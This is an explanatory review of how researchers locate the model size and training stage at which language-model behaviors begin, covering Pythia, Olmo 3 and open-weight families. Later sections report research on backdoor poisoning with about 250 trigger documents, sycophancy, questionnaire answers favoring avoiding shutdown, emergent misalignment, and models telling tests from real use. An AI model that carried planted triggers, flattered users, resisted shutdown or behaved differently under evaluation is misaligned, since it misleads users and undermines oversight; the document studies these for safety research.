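Measures of gender bias varied more between seeds than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, some of which are small or contain poor questions, and doubt that the models differed that much. Either way, repeated runs are more important for studying a tendency than an ability, because one run isn't enough to tell a noisy benchmark from a real change.

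To find runs that had gone wrong, they standardized final accuracy on four benchmarks within each model size and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average. Only two of the 50 runs were flagged, both at 410M. In both, the training loss had spiked and accuracy had dropped suddenly. Two of the ten 410M runs is too small a sample to show how common such failures are (the 95 percent Wilson interval is 6 to 51 percent), but it is enough to make a surprising result from a single 410M run worth repeating.

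They also looked for earlier warnings in the parameters. They summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of its parameters. They then used a hidden Markov model, a method for dividing a sequence into a few recurring states, to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs moved through the states in one direction. The two outliers returned to an earlier state, and had departed from the usual sequence long before their scores fell. The method has limited practical use as an early warning, because predicting a run's final score took at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

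At 160M, the first change between these states came at step 2,000 in every run. At 410M, even without the two outliers, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. A change of state isn't the onset of a behavior, but similar final scores clearly don't guarantee that models developed on the same timetable.

PolyPythias stops at 410M, so it can't show whether larger Pythia models are equally stable. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but that group did not release its intermediate checkpoints. For the larger sizes, the best available substitute is to measure how much a behavior's onset varies across the ten 410M runs, and to distrust any difference in onset between larger models that doesn't exceed that variation.

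### Olmo 3 and its branches

Pythia's controls end where modern post-training begins. The Olmo families cover the later stages, with fewer sizes and looser controls.

OLMo 2, the previous generation, ranges from 1B to 32B parameters. The developers pretrained the 7B model on 4 trillion tokens, then ran midtraining three times from that checkpoint, with 50 billion tokens each time, and averaged the parameters of the three resulting models. They followed the same process for the 32B model, with 6.5 trillion pretraining tokens and four midtraining runs.

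These parallel runs partly test how much results vary by chance at sizes that PolyPythias doesn't reach. Ettinger and colleagues scored the three 7B runs at 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8 on a set of math benchmarks, up from 12.7 before midtraining. Midtraining therefore changed the score far more than the choice of run did. But all three runs started from the same pretrained model, so they don't measure variation in pretraining.

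Olmo 3 has public checkpoints throughout training at both of its sizes, 7B and 32B. After pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension (training on long documents), the family divides into three branches.

The Think branch trains the base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR to produce models that write out their reasoning before answering. At 32B, the checkpoint at step 750 of reinforcement learning became Olmo 3 Think, and the same run continued to step 2,300 to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Benchmark scores were still rising when the run stopped.

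The RL-Zero branch, which skips SFT and DPO, exists only at 7B. It includes separate models trained on math, code, precise instruction following and a general mixture. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the branch's training problems and the pretraining and midtraining text, so that gains during reinforcement learning would not come from problems the base model had already seen.

The Instruct branch produces models that answer directly, and it has its own SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. Ettinger and colleagues describe it, like the other two branches, as post-trained from the base model. That description would also fit a run that started from a checkpoint on the Think branch, in which case anything learned during Think SFT would already be present when Instruct SFT began. Before attributing a behavior to Instruct SFT, a researcher should check the training configuration to see which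 checkpoint that stage started from, and test that checkpoint too.

The base stages need the same care, because most of a change can happen in a small part of training. On the math benchmarks, the 7B model scored 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after long-context extension. Midtraining used less than 2 percent of the tokens. Comparing only the last pretraining checkpoint with the finished base model would show the rise but not which stage caused it.

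OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the reasoning in the midtraining data. In the instruction data, the developers used blank lines in place of the special markers that separate turns in a chat. In a trial that kept the markers, the model produced them in its answers, and its score on the math problems of GSM8K fell from 49 percent to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. A prompt format that suits the post-trained models can therefore be unfamiliar to the base model, even though it has seen plenty of instructions.

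### How the two sizes of Olmo 3 differ

Comparing the 7B and 32B models is harder than comparing two Pythia sizes, because the developers adjusted the recipe for each.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 4 million | 8 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens, with the schedule cut short |
| Midtraining | One run of 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, averaged |
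| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens, last three checkpoints averaged |
| Think post-training data | 7B version | 32B version |

At the same pretraining step, the 32B model has trained on twice as much text as the 7B model. At step 100,000, that is about 0.8 trillion tokens versus 0.4 trillion, so a researcher has to match these checkpoints by tokens. The larger model also has the higher learning rate, the reverse of Pythia, although its larger batches partly compensate.

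The two versions of the Think data use similar sources in somewhat different amounts. For SFT, the 7B version has 83,054 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and the 32B version has 76,209. Differences this small probably wouldn't explain a large gap in behavior, but they could affect a rare behavior. The release lists only one set of Instruct data, with no size in its name, so the Instruct branch is better for comparing the two model sizes.

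At 32B, the finished midtraining checkpoint is the average of two runs, so neither run passed through it. It also performed better than either run, scoring 69.7 on the math benchmarks compared with their 66.8 and 65.4. A behavior could likewise appear or disappear because of the averaging rather than any training step. To find where a behavior begins during midtraining, a researcher should follow one of the two runs and treat the averaging as a separate stage.

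Olmo 3 has only two sizes, so it also provides little evidence about the size at which a behavior begins. If the 32B model shows the behavior and the 7B model doesn't, the onset could be anywhere in between, and any of the differences in the table could have contributed.

### Other suites

Ettinger and colleagues count several other recent families as fully open, including Apertus (a Swiss-led project), Marin (from Stanford) and K2-V2 (from the LLM360 group). The training stages of these families don't correspond neatly to Olmo's. For example, the Apertus developers added long documents during the last phase of their cooldown, the late part of training in which the learning rate falls to its final value. If a behavior appeared in that phase, either the long documents or the falling learning rate could be the cause.

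SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, has checkpoints from three training stages. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) uses 29 of them and 30 checkpoints from BLOOM models of five sizes to study when models begin to represent different languages in similar ways. One of its measures is the share of tokens whose internal representation fits another language better than the token's own. In the 1.1B BLOOM model, this share rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

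They describe this as an abrupt transition, and a second measure jumped over the same interval. But with an average of six checkpoints per BLOOM model, a steady rise over those 90,000 steps would look much the same. In SmolLM3, the first measure was already at 0.81 at the earliest checkpoint, step 40,000, so the change had happened by then. Pythia, by contrast, has 11 checkpoints before step 1,000 and 90 more between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Holmström and colleagues also show that the first measure can misrepresent how much the languages share.

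The table compares the main suites. Token totals include midtraining and long-context extension.

| Suite | Sizes | Tokens | Pretraining runs per size | Public checkpoints | Stages | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | 300B | One on each copy of the Pile | 154 per model | Pretraining | Public, exact order known |
| PolyPythias | Five, 14M to 410M | 300B | Ten | 154 per run | Pretraining | Public, exact order known for each seed |
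| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 4.15T at 7B, 7.1T at 32B | One | Pretraining and separate midtraining runs | Base stages and Instruct | Public |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | About 6T | One | Every stage | Base stages, Think, Instruct, RL-Zero (7B) | Public, including post-training |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2T | One | Across three stages | Base stages and Instruct | Mostly named public sources |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T | One | Several pretraining phases | Base stages and Instruct | Public |
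| Marin | 8B, 32B | 12.7T at 8B, 6.5T at 32B | One | Several pretraining phases | Pretraining and cooldown | Public |
| K2-V2 | 70B | 15T | One | Pretraining and four later stages | Base stages and Instruct | Public |
| BLOOM | 560M to 176B | 350B | One | At least 8 per size | Pretraining, plus instruction-tuned versions | Not public when Pythia's training began |

No suite in the table combines many sizes, repeated runs and post-training. A researcher who wants to find both the size and the training stage at which a behavior begins therefore has to use more than one family, and the differences between families become confounds. The researcher could avoid this by applying the same post-training to all the Pythia sizes. This takes much less compute than pretraining them, but the resulting models aren't comparable with any official release.

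### Checks before using a released checkpoint

Developers sometimes replace files after releasing them. Biderman and colleagues published a preliminary version of Pythia, then retrained the suite and overwrote the public files on March 31, 2023. In the preliminary version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large as the others, and the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero rather than to a tenth of its peak. Biderman and colleagues repeated their experiments on the new models and found no important changes, but other groups' early results may come from the old models, which remain available under the label v0.

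The developers also renamed the models in January 2023. They began to count embeddings in each model's size, so 1.3B became 1.4B, 350M became 410M and 19M became 70M. The former 13B became 12B. Someone collecting results from several papers could easily enter one model twice under two names, or treat two versions as one.

Newer suites have this problem too. LLM360 uploaded an updated K2-V2 pretraining checkpoint on January 22, 2026, and Ettinger and colleagues used that version in their comparison. Recording the exact repository revision with each result lets other researchers find the same file.

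Upload mistakes are harder to notice. If a repository holds the same weights under two step numbers, the two measurements will match and look like a period in which the model stopped changing. Comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, finds exact copies before any testing begins. Measuring the loss on one fixed text at every checkpoint finds many of the remaining errors, because a mislabeled or damaged file usually breaks an otherwise smooth curve. A break can also come from training itself, as in the two unstable 410M runs, so the next step is to look for the same spike in the developer's training log.

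Published token counts need checking too. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues list a running total of 5.7 trillion tokens after midtraining and 6.2 trillion after long-context extension, although the extension used only 100 billion. The separate stages add up to about 5.8 trillion. For a sweep along the token axis, it is safer to calculate each position from the step number and batch size, and to restart the count at every stage.

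## Sweeping size while the data stay the same

The cleanest way to find the size at which a behavior begins is to compare models that differ only in their number of parameters and were trained on the same text, in the same order, with the same recipe. Among public suites, Pythia comes closest to this, although its learning rates and layer counts also vary with size.

### Term frequency in Pythia

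Biderman and colleagues used Pythia this way to study the effect of term frequency, or how often a number, name or other term occurs in the training text. Earlier researchers had found that language models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training data. Nobody had established at what model size or point in training this effect begins, because the models with public training data had too few checkpoints.

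In the arithmetic test, each prompt asked for the sum or product of two numbers, the first between 0 and 99 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number, Biderman and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy over all 50 second numbers, then compared that average with how often the first number appeared in the training data. Some prompts also included 4 or 16 solved examples.

The other test used TriviaQA, a public set of quiz questions, with four solved examples per prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Frequency here meant how often all the main names in a question and its answer appeared together in one training sequence. For a question about which river flows through Vienna, that would mean counting the sequences that mention both Vienna and the Danube.

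Biderman and colleagues also matched the counts to each checkpoint, counting terms only in the text the model had trained on by that step. By step 13,000, a Pythia model has trained on only 9 percent of its tokens, so a count over the whole run would mostly cover later text. All the sizes share one data order, so one count per step works for every model. The researchers used the models trained on the deduplicated Pile.

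They concluded that accuracy begins to correlate with term frequency after step 65,000, or about 136 billion tokens, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models throughout training.

The multiplication results support the claim about model size but complicate the claim about timing. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between problems whose first number is in the most common tenth and those whose first number is in the least common tenth. Each prompt included four solved examples.

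| Step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap never reaches 13 points in the 1.0B model, while it ends above 65 in the 2.8B and 12B models. Both larger models already have a gap of about 30 points at step 39,000, so on this task the effect begins well before step 65,000.

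The size at which the behavior appears also depends on the prompt. With no solved examples in the prompt, the 2.8B model's gap never exceeded 11 points, while the 12B model's rose to 42. A researcher who used only such prompts would have placed the onset above 2.8B.

Part of the apparent onset may be the onset of arithmetic itself. Models below 1 billion parameters rarely got the arithmetic right even with 16 examples, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't show a large gap. Some of the most common numbers, such as 1, 2 and 10, are also the easiest to multiply by. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the trivia results showed a similar division by size.

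### Matching on tokens, compute or tokens per parameter

Even this comparison varies the ratio of training tokens to parameters as well as size. Training on 300 billion tokens gives the 70M model about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model 25. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper estimated that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. The 12B model's ratio is close to that estimate, while the 70M model's is more than 200 times as high.

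The extra training can make very small models worse. Van der Wal and colleagues link the mid-training drop in accuracy in their smallest models to saturation, which earlier researchers traced to internal representations with too few dimensions for choosing from a large vocabulary. A comparison at 300 billion tokens may therefore be between a small model that has passed its peak and a large one that is still improving.

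A researcher can match models on compute or on tokens per parameter instead, but fixing one quantity always changes the other two. This table shows what happens when the number of parameters grows tenfold:

| Matched on | Tokens | Compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Same | 10 times as much | One tenth |
| Compute | One tenth | Same | One hundredth |
| Tokens per parameter | 10 times as many | 100 times as much | Same |

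The choice can change the onset. Suppose that a researcher takes the multiplication results above and sets the threshold at a gap of 40 points. The 1.0B model's full run used about 1.45 × 10²¹ operations, leaving out embeddings. The 2.8B model reached that figure at about step 45,800 and the 12B model at about step 10,200. To match on tokens per parameter, the researcher can start from the finished 12B model, which has about 26 without embeddings. The 2.8B model reached that ratio at about step 31,800 and the 1.0B model at about step 10,200. Estimating the gaps at those steps from the nearest measured checkpoints gives:

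| Matched on | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B | Smallest model above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (300 billion) | 13 | 66 | 76 | 2.8B |
| Compute (1.45 × 10²¹) | 13 | About 34 | 13 or less | None |
| Tokens per parameter (26) | 8 or less | Between 13 and 34 | 76 | 12B |

From the same measurements, the onset could be placed at 2.8B, at 12B or at no size. With about three times the compute, the 2.8B model could finish its training run and its gap would be 66 points, while the 12B model's would still be below 30. On a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on less text, and for that reason alone it can lack a behavior that a smaller model has.

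Mid-run checkpoints are an imperfect substitute for finished models, so a proper test would need a separate run for each budget.

The right way to match models of different sizes depends on the question. Matching on tokens shows what extra parameters add when the text is fixed. Matching on compute suits a developer choosing between training a small model for longer and a large one for less time. Matching on tokens per parameter is the natural choice for predicting a developer's next, larger model, if the developer increases data in proportion to size. Many don't. Olmo 3, for example, has about 850 pretraining tokens per parameter at 7B and about 170 at 32B. Some researchers, including Snell and colleagues, avoid the choice by matching models on loss.

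Some onsets line up on only one of these scales. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that, in Pythia models of every size, several internal mechanisms form between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. Two billion tokens is about 29 per parameter for the 70M model but 0.17 for the 12B model. On a plot of tokens per parameter, the 12B model would therefore seem to form these mechanisms about 170 times sooner, although both models formed them after the same amount of text.

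### Number or proportion of poisoned documents

In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a model's training text to give the model a hidden behavior. Larger models usually train on more text, which dilutes the planted documents. This dilution makes poisoning harder if the attacker needs a certain proportion of the data, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250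 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high for gibberish. They counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack.

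With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016 percent for the 13B model. If success had depended on this proportion, attacking the 13B model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The 13B model looks about 22 times as easy to poison as the 600M model when poisoned documents are measured as a proportion of the training data, but size makes almost no difference when they are counted. The count is more useful for judging the threat because an attacker has to write and plant each document.

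Training every size on the same text could not have distinguished the two explanations. Souly and colleagues note that earlier experiments with poisoned pretraining data trained models of all sizes on the same number of tokens. In that design, 0.1 percent of the data is the same number of documents for every model, so both explanations predict the same result. Increasing the data with model size separates them, but larger models might learn from fewer examples while the extra clean text weakens the effect, and the two could cancel out. The runs on half and double the data help because they vary the clean text within one size, but they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models.

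The proportion of poisoned data can be the better axis when the outcome is damage to a model's general quality rather than a hidden behavior. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, and that the exponent changed with model size and training progress.

### The 2022 sweep of size and human feedback

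Perez and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to vary size and post-training together in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They tested internal models of up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Some of the models had no RLHF, so the sweep could in principle separate behaviors that came with size from those that came with RLHF.

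One of the behaviors was sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own view back to them. In a typical prompt, a user gave a short biography and an opinion, for example on language-processing research, and then asked whether the model agreed with a claim on that subject. Nostalgebraist's blog post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) describes the result as sycophancy that rose dramatically with model size, depended little on the number of RLHF steps, and appeared even at zero steps. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models might learn this from internet discussions between people with similar views.

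They also asked about self-preservation in a questionnaire. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more RLHF expressed a stronger one for avoiding shutdown. In its own test, the same paper has a model choose between continuing and stopping, and cautions that this choice doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention.

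The size trend for sycophancy also appeared in another family, Google's PaLM models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave these models three of the same sets of questions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percent from 8B to 62B and by another 10 percent from 62B to 540B. When they removed the user's opinion from the prompts, the models showed no preference for the answers that would have matched it, so the opinion had changed their answers. Training the 8B model to follow instructions raised sycophancy by 26 percent, more than scaling from 8B to 62B did.

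They saw no obvious reason for larger models to be more sycophantic, but suggested that these models might be better at identifying which option matches the user's view. If so, the sweep partly measured reading comprehension. A small model might be just as inclined to agree but unable to work out which letter to choose.

The trend didn't hold for OpenAI's base models. Nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research, and at every size they agreed with the user close to 50 percent of the time, which is chance. The original davinci model agreed 53.7 percent of the time and the newer davinci-002 agreed 53.5 percent. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. In this family, the behavior seemed to come from post-training rather than size.

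Commenters on the post tried to explain the disagreement. One pointed out that nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the sycophantic answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often it was the more likely of the two answers. Switching to their metric barely changed the results. Adding the missing words from the original prompt moved the rates by only a few points, up for one model and down for another. A third possibility was that Anthropic's models at zero RLHF steps weren't true base models, because the company sometimes trained models to imitate a helpful assistant before RLHF began. According to the discussion on the Alignment Forum, Perez ruled this out. Differences in the training data remain a plausible explanation, but neither company has published the data needed to check.

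The questions may also have affected the results. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 audit, found errors and low-quality items in the 2022 dataset. It also found that models often responded very differently to human-written and model-written questions in the same category, so a size trend could depend on which questions a researcher used.

Anthropic has since measured sycophancy and self-preservation with Bloom, a tool that generates test scenarios. A judge model scored each of 100 interactions per set from 1 to 10 for the behavior, which counted as present at a score of 7 or higher. These interactions are closer to what users would encounter than a choice between two letters. But the 16 models compared came from several developers and differed in much more than size, so the results can't confirm or refute the 2022 trend.

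### A minimum size for one recipe

The conflicting results on sycophancy show why the size at which a behavior first appears in one model family doesn't carry over to another. A matched sweep can establish a floor, which is the smallest size at which the behavior appears with a given dataset, amount of training and way of prompting. For the multiplication gap in Pythia, the floor is above 1.0B parameters and no higher than 2.8B, given 300 billion training tokens, four solved examples in the prompt and a threshold of 40 points. The published table has no figures for the 1.4B model, which would narrow the range. Chance could also shift the result, because each size was trained only once on each dataset.

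Knowing this floor lets a researcher who wants to study the effect by retraining a model on altered data use Pythia 2.8B instead of the 12B model. That saves about four fifths of the compute, since training took about 14,200 processor-hours for the 2.8B model and about 72,300 for the 12B.

The smallest model size that shows an effect can be much lower under another training recipe, as it was for MMLU once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models extra task training. So a developer can't assume from the Pythia results that a 1B model lacks the effect if it trained on trillions of tokens or on data with a large share of math problems. The developer would have to test that model directly.

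## Sweeping size across open-weight releases

To test newer models directly, researchers mostly use open-weight families such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Their developers change more than the parameter count between sizes, so size comparisons are less controlled than with Pythia, but the models are much more capable. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the six standard Qwen3 models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. The 32B base model answers 84 percent of MMLU questions correctly, while no Pythia model scores above chance on that exam without extra training.

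These families also include models that are already assistants, which some questions require. To test whether a training method turns a helpful assistant malicious, a researcher has to start with a helpful assistant. Pythia has no such assistants, and Olmo 3 has them at only two sizes.

### Emergent misalignment from 0.5B to 32B

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Their models produced answers encouraging users to harm themselves and claiming that AI should enslave humans.

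The effect was hard to study in open-weight models. Training on insecure code produced it in a 32B Qwen model specialized for programming, but not in the ordinary 32B chat model. Even the programming model gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time, and 33 percent of its answers were incoherent.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In each dataset, users ask innocent questions and the assistant gives harmful answers, such as recommending the wrong vitamin. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

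They then asked every model the same eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

| Model | Training | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | LoRA | Up to 9% | 95% |
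| Qwen 14B | Smallest possible LoRA, in one layer | 9.5% to 21.5%, depending on the dataset | Over 99.5% |
| Qwen 14B | All parameters, one pass through the data | Up to 36% | Over 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | All parameters, three passes | Reached 10% | Over 98% |
| Qwen 32B | LoRA | 18% to 39%, depending on the dataset | Over 99% |

All nine models became misaligned to some extent with all three datasets, so the sweep did not find a size at which misalignment begins. If there is one, it is below that of the smallest model tested. Qwen and Llama behaved similarly, and both misalignment and coherence increased weakly with size. Gemma's misalignment rates were much lower on every dataset.

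Only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so a model that often writes nonsense will have a lower misalignment rate. Incoherence can't explain the whole difference between the smallest and largest models, though. Even if all of Llama 1B's incoherent answers had been misaligned, its rate would have been 14 percent, still below the lowest rate for Qwen 32B.

The fine-tuning method affected the results about as much as size did. The 14B Qwen model's rate ranged from 9.5 to 36 percent depending on the dataset and how many parameters Turner and colleagues trained. A size trend measured with one method might therefore be steeper or flatter with another.

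Eight questions also make it hard to measure a weak trend. Under the formula for repeated responses, answers to eight prompts are equivalent to at most 8/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is 40 answers, which gives a rate of 20 percent a standard error of about 6 points. Comparisons between sizes are more precise because all the models answered the same questions, but that precision applies only to those eight questions.

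### How far the misalignment spreads

Betley and colleagues' insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of the questions they selected for their main results, but to only 5.7 percent of a set they had fixed in advance. That was barely higher than the 5.2 percent for a version of GPT-4o jailbroken to comply with harmful requests. Turner and colleagues then replaced the code with advice in plain English, which is also what most of the test questions ask for. In an online discussion, one reader objected that the new datasets were too similar to the test. The reader accepted that misalignment had spread between topics, but didn't think the spread was broad enough to deserve the name.

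Turner and colleagues replied that the disagreement was largely about definitions. They considered it a big step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband, even though both are advice. They also found that after training on extreme sports, 90 percent of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. But they acknowledged that their main metric doesn't measure how far misalignment spreads. A later analysis found that finance came up more often in answers from the smaller finance-trained models than in answers from the larger ones.

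The objection also applies to the size trend. If smaller models stay closer to the training topic, the trend could arise partly because larger models are better at applying a pattern to new subjects. A researcher could check this by scoring each answer's distance from the training topic and plotting that score separately against size.

Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on training models to imitate bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced it with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had received no safety training.

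### Evaluation awareness across families

Turner and colleagues at least gave every model the same harmful training, but most comparisons of open-weight models use them as released. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, one such comparison, reported that the models' internal separation between test prompts and ordinary ones grows with size as a power law.

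The study used 203 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was written to suggest a test and the other to suggest ordinary use. For each layer of a model, the probe was the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. The researchers used these probes to rank 400 new prompts. They took the best layer in each model and plotted how far its score was from 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

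In a power law, separation = a × sizeᵇ, and the exponent b determines how quickly separation grows with size. The study shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent, so it can't be used to calculate the expected separation in a larger model. Choosing the best layer also slightly favors larger models, since they usually have more layers and so more chances to score high by luck.

The evidence for a trend within families is thin. The study reports 15 models, but it lists only ten outside the excluded Qwen family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a trend, and its 27B model was an outlier. The result also depended on the prompt format, as the GPT-OSS model had a much higher peak with the default chat template than with two alternatives.

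Manek used the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts on 11 models from three families, and found no common trend. With 200 prompts of each kind, a score has a standard error of about 0.03. Gemma 2's decline from 0.76 to 0.59 is far larger than that. The difference between Qwen 2.5 at 14B (0.75) and 32B (0.73) could be noise.

The best layer also changed with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it was near the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B, but among the first few layers at 14B and 32B. Probing every model at the same relative depth would therefore have given a different size trend.

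Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 77 percent at 2B to 51 percent at 27B. The two Qwen models with the strongest internal signals, 1.5B and 3B, did no better than chance. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest signal of all, at 0.87, but it gave usable answers to only 60 percent of the prompts, and about half of those answers were right.

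Manek ran two more tests to check whether Qwen's training data contained benchmark material, the suspicion behind its exclusion from the earlier study. Given the first 60 percent of a benchmark question, Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than other model families did. The benchmark questions were also less predictable than similar questions for all the models, whereas memorization should have made them more predictable. These tests don't rule out broader exposure to writing about AI testing, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen. With Qwen included, the trend no longer looks universal.

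### Unequal amounts of text

Part of the disagreement between families may come from how developers train the different sizes. Google DeepMind trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more data. The token counts below come from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and include images. The last two columns are calculated with the usual compute formula, excluding embeddings.

| Size | Parameters without embeddings | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
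|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.7 billion | 2 trillion | 2,900 | 8.4 × 10²¹ |
| 4B | 3.2 billion | 4 trillion | 1,200 | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 12B | 10.8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,100 | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 27B | 25.6 billion | 14 trillion | 550 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

The 12B model has 3.4 times as many parameters as the 4B model and was trained on three times as much data, with ten times as much compute. If a behavior first appears at 12B, the extra data is as good an explanation as the extra parameters. With Pythia, a researcher could compare two sizes after the same number of training tokens, but Google doesn't release the intermediate checkpoints needed for this comparison.

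Unlike the other sizes, the 1B model can't process images, and its maximum input is a quarter as long as theirs.

Qwen3's developers pretrained every size on the same amount of data, so comparisons across sizes are matched on total tokens, as they are in Pythia. The number of tokens per parameter still varies, from about 60,000 for the 0.6B model to about 1,100 for the 32B model.

### Small models that learned from large ones

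Many small open-weight models learned partly from larger ones. In the form of distillation that *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, a small model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that actually came next. Training minimizes the sum

−Σ P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)

over the possible tokens x. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives a refusal a probability of 0.2 percent, the student learns to do the same, whatever a model of its size would have learned from the text alone.

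Google DeepMind pretrained all four sizes of Gemma 3 this way and began post-training with distillation from a large assistant model. To save computation, the student matched the teacher on 256 sampled tokens per position instead of the full vocabulary of 262,000.

Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning, which means removing parts of a larger trained network. According to the model card hosted by NVIDIA, Meta then used the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets. The 1B Llama model that became misaligned therefore doesn't show that a 1B model trained from scratch would do the same.

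The way these models were trained also makes Manek's results harder to interpret. The model with the strongest internal signal, Llama 3.2 1B, was one of the two that Meta had pruned and distilled. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that Google trained the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens respectively, and distilled the two smaller ones from the largest. The signal weakens with size in this family, but comparing the sizes also means comparing two students with their teacher. The students had stronger signals than the teacher, which suggests that distillation doesn't simply copy every internal property.

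For Qwen3, the main difference is in post-training. Its developers post-trained the 32B model and a 235B model in four stages. They first trained the models to imitate long written-out reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. Next, they fine-tuned the models to answer with or without visible reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task.

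The 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models skipped all four stages. They were trained first to imitate responses from larger models, then to match the token probabilities of the 32B or 235B model on responses they generated themselves. The developers report that this took a tenth of the processor time of the four-stage process and gave better results. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for the small models in a later family that also handles images.

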